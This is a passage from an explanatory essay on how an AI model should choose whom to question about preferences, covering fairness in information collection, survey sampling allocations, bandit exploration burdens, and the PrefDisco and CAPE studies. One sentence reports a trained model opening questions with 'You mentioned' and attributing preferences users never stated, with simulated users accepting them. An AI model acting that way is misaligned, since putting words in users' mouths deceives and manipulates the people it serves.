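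The sushi figures depend on how the system guesses preferences it hasn't asked about. Since everyone likes exactly two of the ten kinds, nine answers determine the tenth, and a system that used this would stop at nine questions and leave everyone with 7.3. A system that guessed that each person liked none of the ten would be wrong about two kinds for everybody, and everyone would get 8 without answering anything. The simulated system apparently did neither. The test is better evidence that the best number of questions can depend on inequality aversion than that the best number is ever nine or ten.

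Designers also have to decide what counts as the worst case. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) choose questions for one decision-maker, such as a housing agency in Los Angeles that needs a policy for allocating scarce homes. Their worst case ranges over everything the decision-maker might want, given the answers so far, and not over different people. They tried both maximising the lowest possible utility and minimising regret, which is how far the recommendation could fall short of the best one available. The two goals led to different questions, so deciding to protect against the worst case doesn't by itself determine what to ask.

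### When extra weight changes who gets a question

In the travel model, the majority answers questions that are asked to help the minority, because the system can't tell the two groups apart. An assistant can often tell users apart to some extent, as with Ana and Ben, and then the person who benefits from a question is also the one who must answer it. This makes inequality aversion weaker than it looks.

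No weight on Ben's welfare can justify a question that leaves him worse off on average, even if he is badly served, because the weight applies to his trouble as well as his gains. For his small request, the question brought him a benefit of 0.08 and caused him 0.1 worth of trouble. If both count five times over, the comparison becomes 0.4 against 0.5.

The formula can still call for more questions, because it penalises bad results as well as low averages. For example, with $\gamma = 3$ and 1 added to each score as before, Ana's 95% chance of the right reply is worth the same as a certain score of 0.865. Asking the question gives her a certain 0.9, so the system asks her too. Aversion to unequal results therefore makes the system cautious with everyone, including the people it knows well.

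Extra weight does determine who gets asked when questions are limited. If a company can collect only a certain number of answers, each one it collects from Ana leaves one fewer to collect from Ben. Most of the research on gathering more information about badly served people assumes such a limit.

### Collecting more about people who are hard to classify

The idea predates today's assistants. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues applied it to systems that make decisions about people, such as whether a household is poor enough to receive aid. They compare such a system to a hospital, where doctors keep ordering tests until they are sure enough of the diagnosis. Some patients need more tests than others, and a fair hospital provides them so that everyone gets a diagnosis of similar quality.

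They proposed two methods. The simpler one sets a budget for each group, for example ten facts about every rural household and five about every urban one. The other works person by person. The system collects one fact at a time and recalculates the probability that the household is poor. It stops when the probability rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one, when there are no more facts to collect, or when further facts are no longer making it much more confident. The system can therefore collect far more facts about one person than about another in the same group.

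Both methods limit the average number of facts collected per person. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025), which covers the wider field of choosing what to find out before making a prediction, contrasts this with a fixed limit for each case. A fixed limit stops the system at the same point for everybody, whereas an average limit lets it collect fewer facts in easy cases and more in hard ones.

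Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested the methods on four public datasets. The largest came from a 2016 survey of 70,305 Mexican households, 36% of which were below the official poverty line. It had 183 facts about each household. For predictions, they used a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. When a tree needed a fact that the system hadn't collected, the model followed both branches and combined the results.

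Urban households were easier to classify than rural ones. Given the same facts about everyone, the model would make more mistakes about rural families, wrongly denying aid to some and wrongly granting it to others. Earlier researchers had proposed evening out such errors by randomising some of the decisions about the group that the model classified better. This equalises the error rates, but it discards information the system already has and harms people at random. It also does nothing for the other group, because the decisions about its members don't change.

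Noriega-Campero and colleagues gave the groups different budgets, which equalised both kinds of error without randomisation. With the same average number of facts per household, their methods made fewer errors of both kinds than randomised correction over most of the range they examined. The person-by-person method usually did even better, because it did not collect unnecessary facts about rural households that were easy to classify. Two smaller datasets, on credit and heart disease, gave similar results. On a fourth dataset, on the incomes of white and non-white Americans, no pair of budgets could equalise both error rates.

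These were simulations on complete records, with each fact hidden from the system until it "collected" it, so nobody had to answer any questions. Randomised correction was also an easy method to beat, since it works by making decisions worse. Equal error rates don't guarantee that the badly served group gains much, because a system can also reach equal rates by collecting less about urban households until it classifies those households as badly as rural ones.

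### From equal errors to better outcomes

In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020) object to the goal of equalising error rates, citing earlier findings that this can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They would rather maximise the total benefit while requiring that each group receive at least a set amount.

In their example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants, and each loan costs $400. Five applicants have long credit histories, and a loan to each has an expected social benefit of $750. The other eight have no formal history. Loans to half of them would bring a benefit of $1,000 each and loans to the rest would bring nothing, but the lender can't tell which are which, so each has an expected benefit of $500. Without investigating, the lender funds the five applicants with histories, for a total expected benefit of $3,750.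 But the lender can investigate the other eight for $50 each, which costs $400 in total, the price of one loan. On average, the lender finds four applicants whose loans would bring $1,000 each and funds them with the remaining $1,600, for a total benefit of $4,000.

The lender investigates the people it knows least only because the information could change its decision, and it would learn nothing useful about the other five. This is the same value-of-information rule with a minimum benefit added for each group. In a test on German credit records, the group of interest was people who didn't own their homes, and an investigation cost a tenth as much as a loan. When the lender had to provide that group with $50,000 in benefits, it achieved $102,000 in total without investigating anyone and $119,000, or 17% more, by investigating selectively.

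In the lending example, the five applicants with good histories lose their loans to the four whom the lender discovers, whereas an assistant can learn what Ben wants without taking anything from Ana. The lender also pays for its own investigation, while an assistant's question takes the user's time.

Bakker, Riverón Valdés and colleagues (2019), in *DADI*, trained an agent by trial and error to decide after each fact whether to collect another or stop. They aimed for accurate predictions that were independent of group membership, rather than for equal error rates. Other papers deal with the data used to train a model. The method in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) updates the model at each step with an example from whichever group it currently serves worst. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) identifies the groups that are harder to classify during data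 collection and gathers more examples from them. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, add that groups differ in how much each new example improves the model and in what an example costs. In their simulation of genetic risk scores, a strategy that accounted for both did better than sampling groups equally or in proportion to their size.

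### Dividing a fixed number of answers

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question of whom an assistant should ask. It considers a company that trains a model to suit many different people. The company has pairs of possible replies and needs to know which reply in each pair each person prefers. It can collect only a fifth of these judgements from the people themselves, and it uses a language model to predict the rest. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so the company has to decide whose real answers to collect.

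Their method estimates how wrong each guess is likely to be by comparing it with the predictions of three other models. It then picks the answers one at a time, weighting each person's expected improvement according to how badly the data currently represent that person. The weights come from the same family of formulas that Park and colleagues use, and the strongest setting in the main experiments corresponds to $\gamma = 6$. Ding and colleagues prove that with enough aversion to inequality, their formula selects the allocation that is best for the worst-represented person. Their maximin rule never ends the questioning, because each answer removes an error and places no burden on the person.

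Giving extra weight to poorly represented people made little difference in practice. Ding and colleagues tested the method on collections of simulated people with invented preferences, and on real survey answers from four regions. In the simulated African collection, the average accuracy score started at 81.9 out of 100, and at 77.1 for the worst-represented tenth of people. Asking questions where the guesses seemed most wrong, with no extra weight for anyone, raised these scores to 90.4 and 87.5. The gap shrank from 4.8 points to 2.9, although the objective did not reward a smaller gap. Across the four main simulated collections, increasing the extra weight for poorly represented people then added only 0.08 to 0.29 points for the worst-represented tenth.

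One reason is that the starting scores were fairly close together. Even at the strongest setting, an improvement for someone in the worst-represented tenth counted only about 25% more than the same improvement for an average person. The weights would matter more in a population where some people were served very badly. But the result fits the case of Ana and Ben, where a rule that only compared benefits with drawbacks closed most of the gap. A system that can find its own mistakes will already direct many of its questions to the people it serves worst.

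Ding and colleagues also tried favouring a group made up of a random tenth of the people. Doubling that group's weight, with no aversion to inequality, gave it more than a third of all the questions and raised its score by 9 to 10 points. The scores of the worst-represented people fell, because most of them were outside the group. A company trying to help badly served users by favouring a category such as newcomers could have the same problem, since some newcomers are easy to serve and some long-standing users are not.

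### The trouble of being examined

Neither Active Fairness nor the method of Ding and colleagues includes a penalty for the burden of answering questions. Noriega-Campero and colleagues assume that every fact is equally burdensome to collect, and they leave to future work the money, privacy and opportunities a person may lose through an inquiry. This omission hardly matters when the facts are already in a survey, but it matters a great deal when the system has to ask for them.

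Suppose an assistant applied the person-by-person method to Ben and kept asking until it was 90% sure of what he wanted. It starts out 60% sure, and Ben's answers are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. It will need between seven and eight questions on average, and will then send the right reply about 95% of the time. Judged by its errors, the assistant serves Ben as well as it serves Ana. But if each question reduces his benefit by 0.1, the questions take away about 0.76 in total and leave him with 0.19. He would have had 0.60 if the assistant had guessed without asking.

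Some methods do include the burden of answering. Qu, Kok and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden*, work on psychological studies that question people repeatedly over days or weeks. Too many questions lead participants to answer carelessly or drop out, so their system decides what to ask each participant each time. Its training objective adds prediction errors to a penalty for every question, which can stand for effort, time or risk. In a test on forecasting daily drinking, it asked fewer questions with little loss of accuracy. But the objective sums the penalties across all participants, and a question carries the same penalty whoever answers it, so asking one participant forty questions and another none counts as the same burden as asking each of them twenty.

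## Sharing the burden of being asked

Some researchers care about who answers a system's questions as well as how many it asks in total, and they think the work of teaching it should be shared fairly.

Their concern is strongest when one person's answers improve the service for similar users, because that person can end up working mainly for others' benefit. In Ben's small request, the question was worth 0.08 to him and caused him 0.1 worth of trouble. Suppose his answer would also improve the replies that ten other newcomers get, by 0.01 each. The total benefit is now 0.18, which exceeds the trouble, so a company that adds up everyone's benefits and trouble would ask the question. Ben ends up 0.02 worse off, while the ten others get better replies without doing anything.

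People like Ben will tend to get these questions because the system has most to learn from them. *Signed Exposure* (2026), which studies systems that direct possibly harmful attention at people, points out that such a system picks cases because they are uncertain. In its model, a system can learn to equalise the burden between groups with negligible loss. It is harder to decide which kind of equality to aim for.

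### Ninety interviews and ten, or fifty each

Survey designers have faced a version of this decision for almost a century. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, 900 in one group and 100 in another, and can conduct 100 interviews to find out how much detail each group likes, on a scale from 0 to 100. In both groups, the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how much they vary, is 10. The standard error of a group's average is roughly how far the interviewees' average is likely to be from the true one, and it equals 10 divided by the square root of the number of interviews in that group.

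In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a formula that divides up the interviews so as to make the overall average as precise as possible:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

Group $h$ has $N_h$ members and a standard deviation of $S_h$, and it gets $n_h$ of the $n$ interviews. The two groups have the same standard deviation, so this Neyman allocation is proportional to their sizes and gives them 90 and 10 interviews. To estimate both groups' averages equally precisely, the company needs 50 interviews from each. The table also includes a compromise between these two allocations.

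| Interviews (large group, small group) | Chance of an interview, large group | Chance of an interview, small group | Standard error, large group | Standard error, small group | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 10 | 10% | 10% | 1.05 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 75, 25 | 8.3% | 25% | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| 50, 50 | 5.6% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

With 50 interviews for each group, a member of the small group is nine times as likely to be interviewed as a member of the large group. Compared with a proportional split, the compromise of 75 and 25 makes the error in the overall average only 6% larger and cuts the small group's error by more than a third. Neyman's formula would also give 75 and 25 if the small group's scores varied three times as much as the large group's. Even a company that cares only about the overall average would therefore ask extra questions of a group with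 varied tastes.

These figures apply if the 1,000 users are a sample of a larger public. If the company cared only about these users, it would learn more from each interview in the small group, because the interviews would cover a large share of that group. The two averages would then be equally precise with about 61 interviews in the large group and 39 in the small one, and a member of the small group would be nearly six times as likely as a member of the large group to be interviewed.

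Government statisticians accept much larger differences. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement B*, the 2024 American Community Survey, a continuous survey of households, went to 15% of addresses in the smallest areas, such as towns or school districts with fewer than 200 occupied homes. It went to between 0.45% and 0.49% of addresses in the most populous census tracts, so a household in a tiny town was at least 30 times as likely to receive it as one in those tracts. The Bureau samples small areas at higher rates because its estimates for them would otherwise be too unreliable.

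Other offices mix the two aims. According to its reply to a freedom-of-information request (*FOI reference*, 2026), the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) can use Neyman's method to divide up the sample for a business survey. It also sets minimum sample sizes, which can mean surveying every business in a small specialist industry. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* presents a method for finding compromises between Neyman allocation and other allocations, and the French statistics office INSEE has put it into practice.

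### When one group does the experimenting

The most developed theory of sharing the burden of learning is about experiments rather than questions. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a system repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it learns about an option only by choosing it. Whenever it chooses an option other than the best one, somebody loses the difference between the two average rewards. Researchers call the total of these losses regret. A system can't avoid all regret, because it has to explore, or try options that may turn out to be bad. The lowest regret it can achieve typically keeps growing at an ever slower rate, with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

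Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, ask who suffers these losses. In their simplest example, people from two equally large groups arrive at random. The system can give members of group A option 1 or option 2, and members of group B option 1 or option 3. The average payoff rises from option 1 to option 3 (0, 0.5 and 0.7 in their simulation), but option 1's average is unknown to the system. Trying option 1 therefore loses an average of 0.5 for someone in group A and 0.7 for someone in group B. Either trial gives the system the same information, so the policy with the smallest total loss runs all the trials on group A.

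A standard algorithm does this, though no one designed it to. It keeps an optimistic estimate of each option's payoff and picks the option with the highest estimate. An option's estimate rises slowly while the option goes untried and falls with each trial. Group A gets option 1 whenever that option's estimate rises above 0.5. Each trial then lowers the estimate, so it almost never reaches the 0.7 at which group B would get option 1. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds, group B's losses almost stopped growing after about 200 rounds.

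The table shows how much each of the two groups loses in the long run under four policies, as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The figures come from putting the simulation's averages into Baek and Farias's formulas.

| Policy | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total loss | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
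| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Smallest loss for the worse-off group | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Under the policy with the lowest total loss, group B gets all the benefit of sharing information. Baek and Farias prove that in this kind of problem, every policy that minimises total regret gives no benefit from sharing to the group whose best available option is the poorest. The conflict disappears if option 1 is group A's best option, because group A then uses it anyway and group B learns about it without adding to anyone's loss.

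Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would have on its own. It rejects the policy with the lowest total loss because one group gains nothing under that policy, which makes the product zero. In the example, group B takes on about a quarter of the trials. Each group then saves half of the most it could save without leaving the other worse off than it would be on its own.

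Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions. No party could gain more without another gaining less, and parties in identical positions get the same. Removing outcomes the rule didn't pick doesn't change its choice, and neither does measuring one party's gains in different units. The last condition would be useful for deciding whom to question, because nobody has a reliable way to compare how much trouble a question causes different people.

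Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, minimise the largest loss that any group suffers, which is the aim in the table's last row. Their algorithm tracks the options that might still be best for some group and spreads trials of them across the groups, while limiting each group's loss. They prove that it comes close to the best possible result, and that the benefit depends on how far the groups' options overlap. With 100 groups, the largest loss in the worst case is about a tenth of what a group would suffer alone if they share all their options, and no smaller if they share none. Unlike Nash bargaining, minimising the largest loss ignores how well each group would do by itself. In the example, group A saves 1.67 and group B only 0.52.

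### What fairness costs

Nash bargaining gives up part of the total saving. In the example, the two groups together save 2.45 instead of 2.86, or 14% less. Baek and Farias call this share the price of fairness, and show that with $G$ groups

$$\text{price of fairness} \le 1 - r\,\frac{2\sqrt{G}-1}{G}$$

Each group has a maximum amount it could save without leaving any other group worse off than it would be on its own, and $r$ is the smallest of these maximums divided by the largest. If the maximums are all equal, $r$ is 1 and the price is at most 9% for two groups and 25% for four. For 100 groups the bound is 81%, which guarantees very little.

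The price of fairness was often much lower in their tests on random problems, but it depended on which options each group had. When each group had a random half of the options, the median was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. When one group could use every option and the others only two each, the median rose from 33% with three groups to 52% with fifty.

Their case study concerns warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can be ten times as high for one patient as for another, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. They used the records of 5,700 patients, whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error, and calculated the long-run losses of a system that learned to choose between a low, a medium and a high dose. The table shows these losses for three racial groups, which the paper labels A, B and C.

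| Policy | Race A | Race B | Race C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total loss | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

The policy with the lowest total loss puts 90% of that loss on race C, whose patients save only 7.6 compared with learning alone. Nash bargaining raises their saving to 24.6 and lowers the total saving by just 0.8%, but race B's saving drops from 69.2 to 49.4. When Baek and Farias grouped the patients by age instead, the saving for those under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4, and the total saving fell by about 6%. No patient received a dose from this system, and the losses come from a simplified model fitted to the records. But the racial comparison shows that a designer who looks only at the total could miss a way to improve fairness with very little added loss.

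*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares people who learn for themselves with a free rider who benefits from watching them. Somebody who learns alone faces losses that keep growing, while the free rider's total loss stays below a fixed limit, however long they continue. If everyone has the same tastes and the others choose well, the free rider only needs to see what they chose, not how their choices turned out.

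### How questions differ from experiments

Like these experiments, questions produce information that is useful to other people, and in both cases a system that minimises the total burden may put most of it on one group. However, a patient in an experiment may get a worse dose than the system could have given them, whereas a person who answers a question usually gets a better reply. When Ben's stakes are 1, the question leaves him 0.30 better off, so it would be odd to say he is carrying a burden for other newcomers. He carries one only when the answer is worth less to him than the trouble of giving it.

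Questions are also harder to move from one person to another. In the example with three options, the system can learn about option 1 from anybody. But only Ben can tell it what he wants, and another person's answer helps only as far as that person wants the same thing.

Finally, experiments and questions may burden different people. Experiments are easiest to run on people with poor alternatives, but questions are easiest to put to people who can answer them with little effort. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem closer to questioning in this respect, because the participants contribute effort. They all want to estimate the same quantity and can take measurements, but each measurement takes some participants more effort than others. A participant's loss is the error in their estimate plus the effort they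 put into measuring.

In one of the paper's examples, each measurement adds 0.033, 0.066 or 0.1 to a participant's loss, depending on which of the three participants takes it. Total loss is lowest when the first participant takes all the measurements, about 95 of them. That participant's loss is then 4.2, compared with 3.6 for working alone, while the other two participants' losses fall from 5.1 and 6.3 to 1.0 each. The burden on the participant who measures grows as more people join. With 100 participants, that person has five times the loss they would have had alone.

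Clinton and colleagues therefore require that nobody end up worse off than they would be alone. In the example, this leaves the first participant no better off while the others take all the gains, so the researchers also consider Nash bargaining and similar rules. For an assistant, the first participant may be like a fluent writer at a desk who has used it for years. A company trying to minimise total effort might put many of its questions to that person, even though it has more to learn from a newcomer.

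### Caps on questions

A company can avoid overloading people by capping the number of questions it asks each of them. Statistics offices have such rules. In the UK, a business with fewer than ten employees gets only one ONS survey at a time. It stays in a monthly survey for at most 15 months, then gets at least three years off from most surveys. A minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 27 July 1998 vol 317 c24W* (1998) dates the three-year break to 1997. The justification is that a form is proportionately more work for a small business than for a large one.

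INSEE's *Principle 9* (2023) sets out how France applies the European rule that statisticians should spread the burden of answering as widely as possible. INSEE commits not to survey the same household twice within five years, unless it is following a fixed panel. The American Community Survey likewise waits at least four years before selecting an address again, so it can sample at most 20% of a town's addresses each year on average. Over five years, it samples three quarters of the addresses in the smallest areas, at 15% a year, and less than 3% of those in the most populous tracts.

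These offices don't apply the cap to businesses whose answers are too valuable to miss. In most industries, ONS includes every business with at least 250 employees in its main annual survey, and INSEE also surveys the largest companies often. ONS says on its website that its selection is fair because businesses of similar size in the same industry have the same chance of selection over time. This principle still allows very unequal treatment of businesses that differ in size or industry.

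A cap on questions per person suits an assistant that is trying to learn what a group, such as newcomers, usually wants. It can ask eight newcomers one question each, so that each loses 0.1, instead of asking one person all eight questions, so that he loses 0.8. When the assistant is trying to find out what Ben himself wants, it would need seven or eight of his unreliable answers to be 90% sure, and the cap makes it stop while it is still unsure.

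### Paying for answers

A company could also pay people for answers that mainly help others. Answering for the sake of ten other newcomers leaves Ben 0.02 worse off, but they gain 0.10 between them, five times what it would take to compensate him. Baek and Farias cite several papers that propose payments to people who explore. Such incentives may be necessary when people can decline. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes how people who are reluctant to explore for the sake of others can all settle on an inferior option and stop learning. The paper also shows that a group can avoid this if each person makes several choices in a row, because each may then explore a little for their own benefit, and these small experiments add up.

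A flat payment would not compensate everyone equally. If the company pays 0.1 per answer, a person who loses 0.05 by answering makes a profit, while someone typing in a second language who loses 0.2 is still worse off. The second person will probably decline, and the company will learn mostly about people who find its questions easy to answer.

Rewarding people for answers also encourages them to make answers up. Clinton and colleagues point out that counting contributions doesn't prevent this, since a participant can invent as many as the rules require. Their method instead compares each participant's submissions with everyone else's, and the more they differ, the more noise it adds to the information that participant gets back. This makes honesty the best strategy if the others are honest, because everyone is measuring the same thing. But preferences vary between users, so an honest user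 who wants Ethiopian food when nearly everyone else wants Italian would look like someone inventing answers, and would get worse service.

### Asking one person on behalf of another

An assistant could direct some questions to users it has a lot of information about, instead of to similar users it has little information about. Suppose Carla has used the assistant for years, and ten newcomers have similar tastes. The assistant has 60% confidence in its prediction of how each newcomer would want to use a new feature. Carla's answer would raise that to 80% for each of them.

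If the right reply is worth 1 to each newcomer, Carla's answer is worth 0.20 to each. Asking them directly is better, because each gains 0.30 after subtracting the trouble of answering. If the right reply is worth only 0.2, as in Ben's small request, a direct question is more trouble than it is worth, so the assistant should not ask any of them. Carla's answer would still give each of the ten newcomers 0.04, or 0.40 in total, at 0.1 of trouble to her. A stand-in is therefore most useful for small matters that come up for many people. Because Carla may gain nothing from answering, the company should make such questions optional or pay her.

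The system also has to know which newcomers resemble Carla, and it has little evidence about newcomers. Jung and colleagues show the importance of this knowledge in their second model, where people judge restaurants by features such as noise or vegetarian options, and each person weights these features differently. A free rider whose weights are a suitable blend of other people's can keep their losses below a fixed limit. But to do much better than someone learning alone, the free rider needs to know both the other people's weights and how those people's visits turned out. A person with unusual tastes may not match any such blend, and then other people's experiences can't substitute for their own. The same limit applies to population priors learned from other people's profiles, which require no new questions.

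### Equal questions and unequal knowledge

The main objection to sharing questions equally is that the system would still have much better information about some people than others. The survey with 90 interviews in the large group and 10 in the small one gives all 1,000 users the same chance of an interview, but the small group's standard error is three times the large group's. Anyone who wants to use extra questions to equalise errors would reject that result, even though members of the small group have no more work to do than anyone else.

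In medicine, people can be harmed when researchers leave them alone. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) describes how trials of experimental vaccines have historically excluded pregnant women, partly to avoid harming the fetus. As a result, these women and their babies have often gone without protection against dangerous infections. Women in general have more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials look for differences between the sexes.

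A defender of burden-sharing can reply that fairness doesn't require asking everyone the same number of questions. According to Chien and colleagues, international guidelines on medical research call for distributing both burdens and benefits fairly. Nash bargaining also counts both, so it can give a group more of the work if the group gains enough from it. By that standard, the survey with 75 and 25 interviews is easy to defend. Members of the small group are three times as likely to be interviewed, and the company learns much more about what they want. Residents of tiny American towns likewise get more questionnaires, but they also get usable statistics about their own town.

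This reply works for questions that help a group, but it doesn't justify an equal cap on questions that help the person who answers them. Such a cap could deny Ben a question that would leave him 0.30 better off, just because Ana didn't need one. The case for sharing is much stronger when Ben's answer would mainly improve the replies other newcomers get. The company can then spread its questions among the newcomers, or pay Ben at least the 0.02 he loses by answering.

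## Asking less and inferring more

Besides changing who answers its questions, an assistant can ask fewer of them, which reduces the burden on everyone. On this view, users the assistant knows little about do best when it asks them a few well-chosen questions, or none, and infers the rest from what other people want and how these users behave. Users can correct the assistant if it guesses wrong.

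The idea is plausible because people want many of the same things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could pick which of two replies better suited a particular person. Models with no information about the person were right 70% to 75% of the time, because nearly everyone likes a clear structure and advice they can act on. A model that was told the person's needs was right at least 97% of the time. General tastes therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over chance, and the person's own needs accounted for the rest.

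### How a question can make the reply worse

Besides the trouble that asking causes, the assistant may handle the answers badly. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models problems from ten existing tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Each problem came from a simulated user with hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon it should contain. The models answered once with no information about the user, once after a chance to ask up to five questions, and once with all of the user's preferences.

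In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), the replies suited users less well when the model asked questions than when it asked none. Each result is an average over many conversations, so the 29% is not the share of conversations in which questions made the reply worse. In the best combination, questions moved the replies about 40% of the way from the generic reply to the fully informed one.

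Li and colleagues think the models overcorrected, changing parts of the reply that had been fine. The models also asked only about 1.5 of the five questions allowed, and models that asked more tended to fit their users better. A model that learns one fact about a user and rebuilds the whole reply around it could easily do worse than one that sticks to a sensible default.

Catering to preferences also made the models less accurate. They got 65.2% of the answers right when they had no information about the user, 61.8% when they had the full preferences, and 60.1% after asking. Most of the drop occurred without any questions, so the conversation was not the main cause. When the researchers forced the models to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more made the answers fit the user's preferences less well in mathematics and science but better in social reasoning.

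These results only partly support asking less. They suggest that one or two careless questions can be worse than none, but also that some of the models should have asked more. Even among these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier, five of the 21 improved on all ten tests by asking questions.

### Predicting a whole profile from a few answers

Several of the same researchers then built a method that asks a user a few questions and infers the rest of their preferences. They call it CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), where a cold start means that the system has no history with the user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask how to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail, the other is a patient with no medical background who wants plain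 advice, and neither is likely to say so unprompted.

CAPE relies on preferences coming in clusters. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Before any new user arrives, the researchers fit a simple statistical model to complete profiles of earlier users. For each preference, a linear regression predicts how strongly a user holds it from whatever the system has learned about their other preferences. The regressions contain about 12,000 adjustable numbers in total, compared with eight billion in the language model used as the main baseline.

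When a new user arrives, the system starts from the population prior. It picks a question and uses the answer to update its estimates of all the user's preferences, including those it didn't ask about. After five questions, it predicts the entire profile and passes the prediction to a language model that writes the reply.

There are two common ways to pick the question. Uncertainty sampling asks about whatever the system is least sure of. Information gain asks the question whose answer should tell the system most about everything else. In CAPE's regressions, the information gain from asking about item $c$ is

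$$I(c) = \sum_{c' \neq c}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'}] - \mathbb{E}_v\,\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'} \mid v_c = v]\Big)$$

Here $v_{c'}$ is the user's preference on another item $c'$, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the system's belief about it, given the answers so far. The formula adds up how much the answer $v$ shrinks that variance, averaged over the answers the user might give.

Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a newcomer wants technical terms, references, a long explanation or jokes. Three newcomers in ten are specialists who want the first three, and the rest want none of them. Half of each group likes jokes. If the assistant asks nothing and guesses that the newcomer isn't a specialist, it gets an average of 1.4 of the four items wrong. Under uncertainty sampling, it asks about jokes because it is least sure about them, which settles one item and leaves an average of 0.9 wrong guesses.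 Asking about technical terms shows whether the newcomer is a specialist, which settles three items and leaves an average of 0.5.

Neither method accounts for the stakes, whereas the value of information does. A question about jokes could score highly even if the user would hardly notice the difference its answer made.

### What five questions added

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of the PrefDisco subjects, with 100 problems in each and 50 simulated users per problem. A typical user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 preferences that might apply to a problem, and CAPE worked with the 15 most relevant. The simulated users answered briefly and volunteered nothing. In a side experiment with more talkative simulated users, a trained model began its questions with "You mentioned" and attributed preferences to users who had never stated them, and the users went along with it.

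The main comparison was with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. In the table, a generic reply scores 0 and a reply based on the user's true profile scores 100.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
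| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE beat reinforcement learning by about 12 points on average. It also reached the same fit with 2.5 times fewer questions in mathematics, 7 times fewer in medicine and more than 15 times fewer in the other two subjects. In those two, reinforcement learning still had a worse fit after 15 questions than CAPE had after one.

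The rival hardly adapted to users' answers. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions in the same order. It got one reward at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which of the five questions had helped, whereas CAPE's regressions learned from every item in every profile. In an example the researchers picked out, both systems began by asking two users whether they wanted a conversational tone. The first strongly did and the second strongly did not. CAPE next asked the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions, and eventually found all three preferences of each. The rival asked both users about academic citations, which neither cared about, and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

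The row for the population average is at least as important as CAPE's. That method asks no questions and gives everyone with the same problem a reply suited to the average user, yet it beat reinforcement learning in three of the four subjects. CAPE's 15-to-1 advantage is therefore over a system that did worse in most subjects than one that asks nothing. Compared with the population average, CAPE's five questions added 5.3 points, or about one point each.

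CAPE always asks its five questions and doesn't account for the burden they place on the user. If a generic reply has a benefit of 0 to the user and a perfectly fitted one has a benefit of 1, five questions add about 0.05. They are worth asking only if each one reduces the benefit by less than about 0.01, which is a tenth of the reduction per question for Ben. The first question may well help more than the later ones, so a system that could stop early might do better than either method.

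The choice of question made almost no difference to the average score. On the judging model's five-point scale, random questions scored within 0.01 of the best strategy in every subject, and information gain and uncertainty sampling were never more than 0.01 apart. The researchers chose the best strategy for each subject on separate data, and pure information gain was best only in common sense. In another comparison, well-chosen questions saved the user about one question in six. Almost all of the improvement came from what CAPE inferred from the answers, since without the correlations between preferences it barely improved on the population average.

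To infer this well, a system needs existing user profiles. In the experiment, language models invented the users, who may be more alike and more consistent than real people. A real company would need earlier users to answer questions about everything, so CAPE would shift some of the burden from newcomers to them.

### Starting without a survey

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, try to do without those earlier users. They ask a language model about the trade-offs a person is likely to make, such as how many francs a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. They convert its answers into a starting belief, which the system updates with each choice the person makes.

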